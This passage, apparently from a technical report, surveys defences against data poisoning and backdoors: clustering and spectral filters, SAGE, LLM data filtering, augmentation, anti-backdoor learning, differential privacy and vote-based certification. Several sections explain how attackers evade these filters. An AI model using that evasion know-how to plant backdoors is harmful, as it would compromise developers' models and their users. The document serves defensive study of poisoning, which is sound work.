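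K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the operator has to decide whether either is poisoned. Comparing their sizes takes the least computation. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while in poisoned classes the smaller cluster usually held about as many examples as had been poisoned. A statistic that measures how well two clusters fit the data was less reliable, because its values for clean and poisoned classes overlapped. The most reliable method was to train another model without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. If it assigns most of them to a single other class, they are probably poisoned.

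The method also achieved perfect scores on traffic signs and film reviews, but in all these experiments poison made up at least 10% of the target class. The camera company has about 10,000 photographs per class, so 250 poisoned ones would make up about 2.4%. K-means might then split the class by an ordinary difference, such as day and night, and leave the poison hidden in one half. The method is also weak against subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

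### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a model on the suspect data, but they give each example a score instead of sorting the class into two groups. The procedure is:

1. Train a model, and use one of its later layers to compute features h(x) for every example x in a class.
2. Centre the features by subtracting the class average, h̄.
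3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred features. This is the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: s(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)².
5. Discard the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the operator thinks could be poisoned, and train a new model from scratch.

The trigger predicts the attacker's label so well that training amplifies it, pushing the features of all the poisoned examples in a similar direction. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average features of clean and poisoned examples. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned examples get high scores.

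Tran and colleagues proved that a threshold on the score separates the two groups, with an error rate below ε in each, whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The rarer the poison, the larger the squared distance must be for this guarantee to apply. It must be at least 120σ² at ε = 5% and 1,200σ² at ε = 0.5%.

In the main experiments, the researchers added 500 mislabelled, triggered images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The filter left at most seven of them in any of the eight attacks. After retraining, the models responded to the trigger barely more often than a clean model, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

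Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that spectral signatures failed against a single-pixel trigger when there were between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, although 125 were enough for an attack success rate of 63%. The filter discarded clean images instead, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one with no defence. An attacker could also hide a larger set of 500 poisoned images by dividing them into two groups with different trigger pixels.

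The problem was that clean images often vary more in some other direction, and v then follows this natural variation. SPECTRE estimates the mean and spread of the clean data with methods that a small share of poison barely affects. It then rescales the features so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poison stand out. The final score combines several directions. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount of poison tested in the single-pixel experiment, but it still requires training twice and estimating how much poison there is.

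Clean-label attacks can defeat both versions. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose features hardly differ from those of genuine target images. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers ran the filter on the class they knew contained the poison. More generally, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows that attackers can design poison to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean features, with little loss of attack success or clean accuracy.

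### Cleaning with a few verified examples

Han and colleagues approach clean-label attacks differently. Their filter, SAGE, compares the training data with a handful of examples that an expert has verified, some of them as poisoned. It uses a feature extractor trained on a separate set of images, so the poison cannot influence the features. For CIFAR-10 the verified set had 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The score of a training image x is

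p(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(t · sim(x, xⱼ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(t · sim(x, xⱼ))

The sums run over the verified images xⱼ, with gⱼ equal to 1 for poison and 0 for clean. The function sim measures the similarity of two images' features, and t controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE discards x if the score is at least 0.5. With 20 clean and two poisoned verified images, SAGE discards x only if the poisoned images have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

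Against the three targeted attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total (up to 2% of the dataset). EPIC, a filter that discards isolated examples during training, removed over 19,000 images when defending models trained from scratch, but fewer than 60 of them were poisoned.

SAGE also cut the attacks' success rates to 5% or less, but comparing success rates with those of undefended models gives weaker evidence than counting the poisoned images a filter finds. In one setting, a filter called Meta-Sift removed only about 24 of the 500 images poisoned by Gradient Matching, one of the three attacks, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. In the same setting, clean accuracy dropped by five percentage points after Deep k-NN removed just 205 of 50,000 images. Losing so few images can hardly explain that drop, so some other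 difference in training probably affected both results.

For clean-label backdoors the researchers used the same training settings throughout and poisoned 10% of the target class. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
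| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

The three Wicked attacks pick the images whose poisoning will have the most effect. Activation clustering was almost useless against them, even though the training data contained as much poison as in some of the early tests where it had worked. SAGE did better, but the trigger still worked on 27% to 46% of inputs, which would be a serious weakness in a security camera.

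SAGE's need for verified poisoned examples may be the greater obstacle. If 250 of the camera company's million photographs are poisoned, an inspector who never made a mistake would have to check about 8,000 to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poison. At that rate, the company would need to inspect at least 57,000 photographs, which would take about 160 hours at ten seconds each, and the inspectors would also mistake some clean photographs for poisoned ones. SAGE is therefore more practical after an incident has exposed a few poisoned examples. Han and colleagues did not test it against attackers who deliberately vary their poison, in which case those few examples would be less useful for finding the rest.

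### Filtering text for language models

Developers of large language models can rarely afford to train twice, and web text has no class labels to divide it into groups. Researchers have adapted the image methods to some narrower tasks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of source code, where attacks succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. *BhashaGuard* (2026) uses a model trained on suspect Hindi text to find poison before retraining, because many languages lack a large clean reference set.

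For pretraining, developers mainly rely on general filters that remove spam, text in the wrong language and poor writing. Graf and colleagues traced planted comments through such filters, which hardly distinguished poisoned pages from others. The filters discarded 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of pages that still had their original comments.

Graf and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as risky. These measures don't require training a model, although some depend on records of where and when each document was collected. They did not test how much poison these measures would stop.

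Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so developers can examine them more closely, but well-written poison is still hard to recognise. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety training while passing checks for harmful content. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data that was about 2% poisoned. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 (1 would mean finding all the poison without false alarms) and missed most of the poisoned examples.

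Developers cannot count on clean post-training to correct these misses, as the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived it.

### How many clean documents does a filter discard?

Even a much better filter would raise many false alarms, because poison is so rare. A collection of 260 billion tokens, the amount behind the largest model in the 250-document experiments, contains about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Suppose that 250 are poisoned, and that a filter catches 99% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean text:

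- Poisoned documents caught: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 247
- Clean documents discarded: 259,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6 million

The filter discards about 10,500 clean documents for every poisoned one. Reviewing everything it flags by hand would take about 7,200 hours at ten seconds per document, or roughly four years of full-time work, so it is cheaper to discard it all unread. Losing 1% of a web-scale collection probably matters little if the losses are spread evenly, but could do real damage if they fall mostly on one subject or on a language with little text to begin with.

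For the same reason, image filters look better in experiments than they would in use. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 dataset was poisoned, SAGE wrongly removed about 0.5% to 1% of the clean images, or roughly one for each poisoned image. If 250 of a million photographs were poisoned, the same error rates would discard between 5,500 and 10,000 clean ones, or 20 to 40 for each poisoned one.

An attacker can respond to a filter by adding more poison. If the filter catches a share c of the attacker's documents, the attacker needs 250 ÷ (1 − c) documents for 250 to survive:

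| Share of poison caught | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 0% | 250 |

Even 25,000 documents are less than 0.01% of the collection. An attacker posting comments on random web pages would still struggle to place that many, because the number of attempts needed would rise from about 190,000 to 19 million.

But an attacker with a copy of the filter can test each document in advance and post only those that pass. The catch rate then falls towards zero, and 250 documents are enough again. Graf and colleagues note that the developers of several open datasets publish their filtering tools, so an attacker may not have to guess how the filters work. Keeping the filter secret makes this harder, at least until the attacker learns which documents it accepted.

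### What filtering costs, and what a small operator can run

Training the camera company's model takes about 300 million forward passes under the assumptions used earlier, and extracting features from a million photographs takes one million more. The extra computation for each filter is roughly:

| Filter | Extra forward passes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, with features from an existing model | 1 million | Up to 500 billion comparisons between pairs of photographs |
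| Activation clustering, judged by cluster size | 301 million | A limit on how much of a class could be poisoned |
| Activation clustering, judged by training without the suspect clusters | 601 million or more | No trusted data |
| Spectral signatures or SPECTRE | 301 million | An estimate of how much poison there is |
| SAGE | 1 million, plus training the extractor once | About 200 verified clean photographs and a few poisoned ones |

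The extra training run takes as much computation as a million cameras use in about seven hours of classification. If the company repeats the whole process for each monthly release, it needs 3.6 billion forward passes a year, about as many as the light check on the cameras in the earlier example. The company can't use last month's model to find a new trigger, because that model never learned the trigger.

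Some methods reduce the amount of training needed. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training the model on those images alone. This took 14 rounds, compared with 80 for retraining on the full dataset. The average error on a test set of clean and triggered digits fell from about 33% to below 1%. Methods such as anti-backdoor learning avoid a separate first run by dealing with suspicious examples during training.

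A small company's training bill roughly doubles, which is usually manageable for a small image model. IBM's free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes activation clustering and can show each cluster as a mosaic of small pictures. With a hundred classes, one person could look through the 200 mosaics in an afternoon. They might notice a group of pictures of people with yellow squares labelled "dog", but they wouldn't notice a clean-label attack. SAGE needs only one graphics processor. Training its extractor took 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 tiny images took four minutes. Checking a million images of that size would take about 80 minutes, and full-sized photographs would take longer.

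Small datasets may also make some poison easier to find. If a fall detector has 5,000 training recordings split equally between two classes, 250 poisoned recordings in one class make up about 10% of it. Spectral signatures worked well on mislabelled images at that level. Poisoned movement recordings might not separate as clearly from clean ones, so the operator should first plant some poison and measure how much the filter catches.

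If the company starts from a checkpoint that contains a backdoor, filtering its own photographs may not protect it. Using the same checkpoint to extract features for the filter is also risky, because whoever corrupted it could have made poisoned photographs produce ordinary-looking features.

Filtering changes the values of the model's weights but not how many there are, so the device needs the same time, memory and battery power for each image as before. Filtering can still lower clean accuracy. SAGE lowered it by at most half a percentage point against the Wicked attacks but by 2.4 points against Narcissus. For the fleet of a million cameras, a drop of 2.4 points would mean 24 million more mistakes a day.

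## Can training be changed so that poison does less harm?

An operator that controls its own training can also change how the model learns, so that the poisoned photographs it misses do less harm. Like filtering, this requires no extra memory or battery power on the camera.

### Mixing the training images

Developers routinely flip, crop and otherwise alter training images at random, a practice called data augmentation, because the added variety improves accuracy. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested whether stronger augmentation also weakens poison.

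One of these, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image over another and mixes their labels in proportion to area:

x̃ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

M is a grid of ones and zeros that selects the pixels to keep from image xᵢ, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of the new picture that comes from xᵢ. If a piece of a van photograph covers 40% of a poisoned picture labelled "dog", the new label is 60% dog and 40% van, and the piece may hide some or all of the yellow square. Another method, mixup, blends two whole images as if both were semi-transparent, which leaves the entire trigger visible but fainter.

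Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on CIFAR-10 images of one class and left the labels correct. When they patched all 5,000 images in the class, the attack success rate was 100% without a defence, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. When they patched 500, the rates were 57%, 42% and 23% respectively. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that in the hardest setting of a similar experiment, CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%.

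CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94% when every training image in the class carried the patch. Most of that gain came from reversing damage done by the poisoning, since the undefended model had learned the patch instead of the class and did badly on ordinary images of that class. With only 500 patched images, accuracy rose from 94% to 95%.

The team also tried *Witches' Brew* (2020), the targeted clean-label attack called Gradient Matching in the SAGE experiments. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images. In a second version, the attacker knew the defence and prepared the poison on a model trained with the same augmentation.

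| Training method | Basic attack succeeds | Attacker knows the defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout (erases a random patch) | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It was the only augmentation that kept the informed attacker's success rate below 50%, but it lowered accuracy by six points, contrary to the paper's title. Each figure averages only 20 runs, so the gap between 75% and 60% for CutMix amounts to about three runs, too few to suggest that knowing about CutMix makes an attacker weaker.

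Mixing two images takes almost no extra computation. MaxUp with four copies of each image should take roughly twice as long as ordinary training. It needs four forward passes to find the highest loss, then the equivalent of about two more to compute the update, while ordinary training needs the equivalent of three in total.

### Unlearning what the model learns too quickly

A trigger such as a yellow square looks much the same in every photograph, while dogs vary a great deal, so a model tends to learn the trigger sooner than a real class. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 in nine ways. In six of them, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two rounds of training, long before the loss on clean images fell that low.

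Their defence, also called anti-backdoor learning, takes 100 rounds:

1. For the first 20 rounds, the training program replaces the loss L with sign(L − γ) · L, where γ is 0.5. Whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the update reverses and pushes it back up. This stops clean examples from reaching a very low loss, while the poisoned ones still tend to fall lowest.
2. The program sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
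3. It trains normally on all the data for 60 rounds to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 rounds, it lowers the loss on the remaining examples and raises it on those it set aside, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the threshold raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated 1% and retrained instead of using unlearning, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, because most of the poison was still in the data. Unlearning works with a small sample because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class.

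Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, although one attack still worked 30% of the time. On unpoisoned data, clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%. Isolating the examples added less than 10% to the training time. However, the researchers used cropping, flipping and cutout in the defence's middle rounds but trained the undefended models without augmentation, so some of the improvement may come from augmentation.

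*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports much worse results for the same defence. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 70.4%. Across ten attacks on a larger network, the average attack success rate was still 28%. The paper promotes a rival method, and its BadNets result for anti-backdoor learning matches the one published by Li and colleagues to two decimal places, so the comparison may not be fully independent. But an operator can check the accuracy loss by training on data it trusts, with no knowledge of any attack.

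Very small amounts of poison pose a different problem, because the camera company would unlearn mostly good data, perhaps from one class that is easy to learn. If 250 of its million photographs are poisoned, at least 9,750 of the 10,000 photographs in the isolated 1% are clean. The lowest poisoning rate Li and colleagues tested was 1%, 40 times the rate in this example. They also found that the loss on poisoned images falls more slowly when there are fewer of them, which would make 250 harder to isolate.

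Li and colleagues left testing against attackers who know the defence to future work. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports such a test for a related method, which repeatedly divides the data during training according to how the loss changes. The test used a trigger designed to make poisoned and clean examples behave alike, and the defence still cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 1.4%.

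The rival method, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a small branch beside the main network to capture the fast-learned trigger. It trains the two to disagree, then deletes the branch. In tests on the larger network, the average attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In a timing test on a smaller network, TR increased training time from 1,052 to 1,332 seconds.

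TR also reports results for rare classes. On nine types of road sign that each made up less than 0.8% of the training data, average accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, although one class lost seven points and another gained ten.

Three attacks designed against TR succeeded at most 1.9% of the time, but this protection depends on the size of the branch. When the branch was larger or smaller than recommended, the two hardest attacks succeeded between 65% and 86% of the time, compared with about 1% at the recommended size. Clean accuracy barely changed, so an operator who does not know the attack would have no warning that the size was wrong.

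### Learning the features without the labels

In ordinary training, wrong labels affect the whole network. The feature extractor learns to detect yellow squares, and the final layers learn to label them as dogs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) separate these two steps in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*.

First, the defender trains the feature extractor without labels, using self-supervised learning. The network learns to give similar features to two randomly altered versions of the same picture, and different features to different pictures. A picture of a person with a yellow square should then have features close to those of other pictures of people. Next, the defender freezes the extractor and trains the final layers on all the labels. A picture with a person's features and the label "dog" tends to have a high loss, so the defender keeps labels only for the half of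 the data with the lowest loss. Finally, the defender trains the whole network on all the pictures, using the model's own guesses for the missing labels.

Depending on the attack, between 6 and 38 of the 25,000 images in this half of CIFAR-10 were poisoned. Against BadNets, the full method cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%. Most of the protection came from the first stage. When the researchers trained the extractor with labels and kept the other stages, attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

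Huang and colleagues estimate that the three stages take about 4, 0.6 and 2 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 6.6 times in total. The figure measured in the TR paper is 13 times. Huang and colleagues did not report accuracy by class, but accuracy on rare classes could fall, because unusual examples often have a high loss and would lose their labels.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence and could redraw the entire image to make poisoned pictures cluster together. The attack worked 99.7% of the time on an ordinary model and 1% of the time on a defended one. They think the trigger failed because the attacker designed it for one trained network and the victim trained another from different random weights. The tests against TR had the same limitation. An attacker who designed a trigger to work across many networks might do better.

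Clean-label backdoors can still get past decoupled training. In the TR paper's tests with the larger network, two of them worked 74% and 87% of the time. Their poisoned examples have correct labels, so they probably don't stand out in the second stage.

A model can also pick up a backdoor during self-supervised learning. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks because, they argue, the attacker must control more than the data. That seems too generous to the defence, because Carlini and Terzis changed only the training data in their 300-image attack, although their model learned from captions as well as pictures. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) found that a version of CutMix reduced the success rate of such attacks to a low level when 0.5% or 1% of the data was poisoned. It therefore makes sense to combine the two defences.

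### Limiting what one example can do

Differentially private training limits the influence of every example, whether or not it looks suspicious. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. As *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the usual version, DP-SGD, makes two changes to the weight update. For a batch of B examples, the update direction is

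g = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C ÷ ‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for one example, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The program clips, or shortens, any gradient longer than C. It then adds random noise in proportion to C, so that any one example's contribution is hard to distinguish from the noise.

The number ε measures the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε is stronger. Under the strict definition, if two datasets differ in one example, no outcome of training can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. One outcome could be that the model classifies people with yellow squares as dogs.

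To get from a clean dataset to one with k poisoned examples, change one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε):

P(outcome with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome with clean data)

With ε = 1, the limits are:

| Poisoned examples | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 21 | 1.3 billion |
| 250 | more than 10^108 |

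If a backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of arising from clean data, five poisoned examples could multiply that chance by 148, to about one in 6,700. With 21 examples, the bound allows even a one-in-a-billion chance to become a certainty. With 250, the bound is above 1, so it provides no guarantee. To keep the factor at 148 for 250 examples, the company would need ε = 0.02 and far more noise. Guarantees against hundreds of poisoned examples usually rely on other methods, such as having many separately trained models vote.

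*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) turned the bound into a minimum number of poisoned examples. To reduce their score (A in the earlier optimisation problem) by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ) ÷ ε examples. For a hundredfold reduction, this is five examples when ε = 1 and 47 when ε = 0.1. DP-SGD normally meets a weaker definition of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability δ. The paper showed that the attacker might then be able to reduce the score to zero, which the strict definition rules out.

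In their experiments, attacks did less damage than the bound allows. The bound may be loose, or better attacks may exist. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites evidence that poisoned examples produce larger gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping limits the size of these gradients and noise obscures their direction, which explains some of the protection more directly.

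Researchers disagree about which part of differentially private training protects against poisoning. *Witches' Brew* treats noise as the main factor, following earlier work by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) cites an argument by Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea that the protection may come from other training settings. If they are right, an operator might get some of the protection with less noise.

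The noise lowers accuracy. Borgnia and colleagues tested DP-SGD against Witches' Brew. A low noise level kept accuracy at 91.3%, but the attack still worked 77% of the time. With five times as much noise, the attack's success rate fell to 1% and accuracy to 81.6%. An attacker who knew about the defence added similar noise when preparing the poison and succeeded 40% of the time.

Huang and colleagues had worse results against backdoors. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DP-SGD left accuracy between 44% and 53% and attack success rates between 15% and 40%. These were its best results after a search over noise levels, and the search used the attack success rate, which a real operator could not measure. DP-SGD did better against a clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, with accuracy of 82% to 88% and attack success rates below 10%.

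Rare classes are likely to lose the most accuracy, because they contribute little to each update and clipping and noise can obscure that contribution. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. A security camera that loses ten points of accuracy on average could lose far more on an uncommon but important class.

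### What the protection costs

The results below come from different attacks and networks, so they give only a rough comparison. The times for CutMix and MaxUp are estimates.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Training time | Success of an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, 500 patched images | 94% → 95% | 57% → 23% | About 1× | 60%, in the targeted test |
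| MaxUp with four cutouts | 92.1% → 86.1% | 90% → 5% | About 2× | 20% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 89.1% → 88.4% on clean data | 97.7% → 7.7% | About 1.1× | Not tested |
| TR | 94.5% → 93.4% | 94.5% → 0.4% | 1.3× | 0% to 1.9% |
| Decoupled training | 94.9% → 92.4% | 100% → 1% | 6.6× to 13× | 1% |
| DP-SGD, higher noise | 92.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 1% | Not reported | 40% |

DP-SGD is slower than ordinary training because it clips each example's gradient separately. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. *Witches' Brew* instead clipped the gradient of a whole batch at once, which is faster but lets one poisoned example dominate the batch.

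The camera company's ordinary training run takes 300 million forward passes. Anti-backdoor learning would add about 30 million, and decoupled training would add between 1.7 and 3.6 billion. At the upper end, the extra computation for one training run would be about as much as the light check uses on a million cameras in a year, and the company would have to repeat it for each monthly release. CutMix is an easy first choice because it adds almost no computation and often improves accuracy, but too many attacks still work against it for it to be the only defence.

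All these methods assume that the operator controls the training software. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) tested its own defence against an attacker who could also alter the training code, and the defence sometimes failed. Like filtering, these methods may fail to protect a company that starts from a backdoored checkpoint. Decoupled training could avoid this by building a new feature extractor, but the company would then have to do the training it downloaded the checkpoint to avoid.

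### Adversarial training and models that keep learning

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model. For each training example, the program looks for the small change δ that increases the loss most, then trains on the altered input with the original label:

minimise over w: the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) for any δ no larger than r

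Training a model to give the same answer despite small changes to its input might also stop a backdoor trigger from working, because a trigger is a change to the input that leads to a wrong answer. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, describes the idea this way.

This argument has two weak points. A yellow square on a jacket is a large change, so it may lie well outside the limit r. The method also assumes that the label y is correct. If a photograph of a person with a yellow square is labelled "dog", adversarial training teaches the model to keep predicting "dog" even when the photograph changes slightly, which could make the backdoor more reliable. *TrojanZoo* also describes an attacker who controls training and combines the attack with adversarial training. The resulting model resists small changes but still contains the backdoor, so further adversarial training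 has little effect on it.

In *Online AutoML* (October 2026), Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang tested a version of adversarial training for models that learn continuously from Internet-of-Things network traffic. These models update as each record arrives, which leaves little opportunity to inspect the data first. The researchers used a public dataset of device traffic and five classifiers. Two were single decision trees, one of which adapts when the data changes, and three combined many trees.

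The researchers tried two attacks. Label flipping gave the chosen records a wrong label, and noise injection changed each feature by up to 10% of its range while leaving the label alone. Neither plants a backdoor, so the study measured accuracy and not attack success. The results for label flipping, at poisoning rates of 0%, 40% and 100%, were:

| Classifier | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
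|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94%, 94%, 6% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94%, 94%, 6% | 94%, 6%, 70% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90%, 19%, 6% | 43%, 30%, 54% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 94%, 29%, 6% | 11%, 15%, 91% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94%, 84%, 6% | 12%, 8%, 6% |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight the 91% accuracy that Streaming Random Patches achieved with the defence when every label was wrong. But with no poison, the defence reduced the same classifier's accuracy from 94% to 11%. An operator doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance, so preparing for an attack that corrupts every label would mean accepting this loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

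The design of the defence probably explains the strange pattern. For each training batch, it adds an example made with the same attack. Against label flipping, that means adding wrong labels to clean data. If there are only two classes, as the accuracy figures suggest, flipping a label that is already wrong makes it right again, so the defence could work best when the attacker has flipped everything. The defence also assumes that the defender knows which attack to copy.

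The Hoeffding Tree's accuracy of 94.2% and precision of 88.8% on clean data are almost exactly what a model would score by always choosing the largest class. Such a model would miss every example of the rarer class even without poisoning.

Noise injection did less damage, and the defence had mixed effects. At a poisoning rate of 40%, the defence raised the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging from 61% to 90%, but with no poison it lowered that of the Hoeffding Tree from 94% to 69%.

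The study doesn't report training times or memory use, which matter on small devices. Adding an extra example for each original one would roughly double the number of updates. The researchers also left repeated runs and significance tests for later, so some differences may be due to chance.

They also checked whether drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes, could reveal the poison. None of the alarms coincided with a flipped label. Under noise injection at 40%, one of the 24 alarms for undefended Leveraging Bagging coincided with a poisoned record. The Hoeffding Tree also triggered 13 alarms on unpoisoned data, so an operator who treated every alarm as an attack would mostly be investigating ordinary traffic.

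## What can be guaranteed against poisoning, and at what price?

Differentially private training can guarantee little against more than a few poisoned examples unless it adds a lot of noise. Researchers usually get a larger certified radius by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. The certified radius is the number of examples that can provably be added or removed without changing a prediction.

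### Splitting the data and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It has three steps:

1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
3. Run all k models on each new input and choose the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

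The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the camera company instead assigned its photographs to the parts in rotation as they arrived, one extra photograph at the start would move every later one to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed.

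The proof is short. Adding or removing one example changes one part, so it changes at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. After r added or removed examples, the lead has shrunk by at most 2r. If class a wins with n_a votes, the certified radius is therefore

ρ = ⌊(n_a − max over b ≠ a of (n_b + t_b)) ÷ 2⌋

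Here n_b is the number of votes for another class b, and t_b is 1 if b would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the company trains 50 models and 34 of them classify an image as "person", 10 as "dog" and 6 as "van". "Person" leads by 24 votes, and switching 12 of them to "dog" would produce a tie at 22 each. The certified radius is therefore 12 if "person" wins ties and 11 if "dog" does. Altering a photograph counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models, so a radius of 12 covers only six altered photographs. The radius can never exceed k/2, which is 25 here.

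Suppose the company's million photographs already include eight poisoned ones. The clean dataset is eight removals away from the one it has, so a radius of 12 proves that models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, even for an image that contains a trigger. The company doesn't need to know the trigger or have any clean data for comparison. However, the proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the training software.

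### How many parts can a dataset support?

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the highest possible radius, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The median radius below is the number of added or removed training examples at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
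|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 50 of them. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts instead of 50 raised the highest possible radius from 25 to 125 but reduced the median radius, because weaker models disagree more often.

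To guarantee a prediction against 250 added photographs, the camera company would need to split its training photographs into at least 500 parts. Each part would contain about 2,000 photographs, or 20 per class, and almost all the models would have to give the same answer. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence on a dataset of N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Nobody has proved this in general, but if it is true, voting with the learner that needs the least data comes within a constant factor of the best possible result.

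An operator can estimate how many parts to split the data into without training the whole ensemble. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, recommend training a single model on a small share of the data. If its accuracy is too low, the ensemble's probably will be too. In their tests on ImageNet, with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 52.5% for one model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Some of this loss may come from the narrower models they used in the ensemble.

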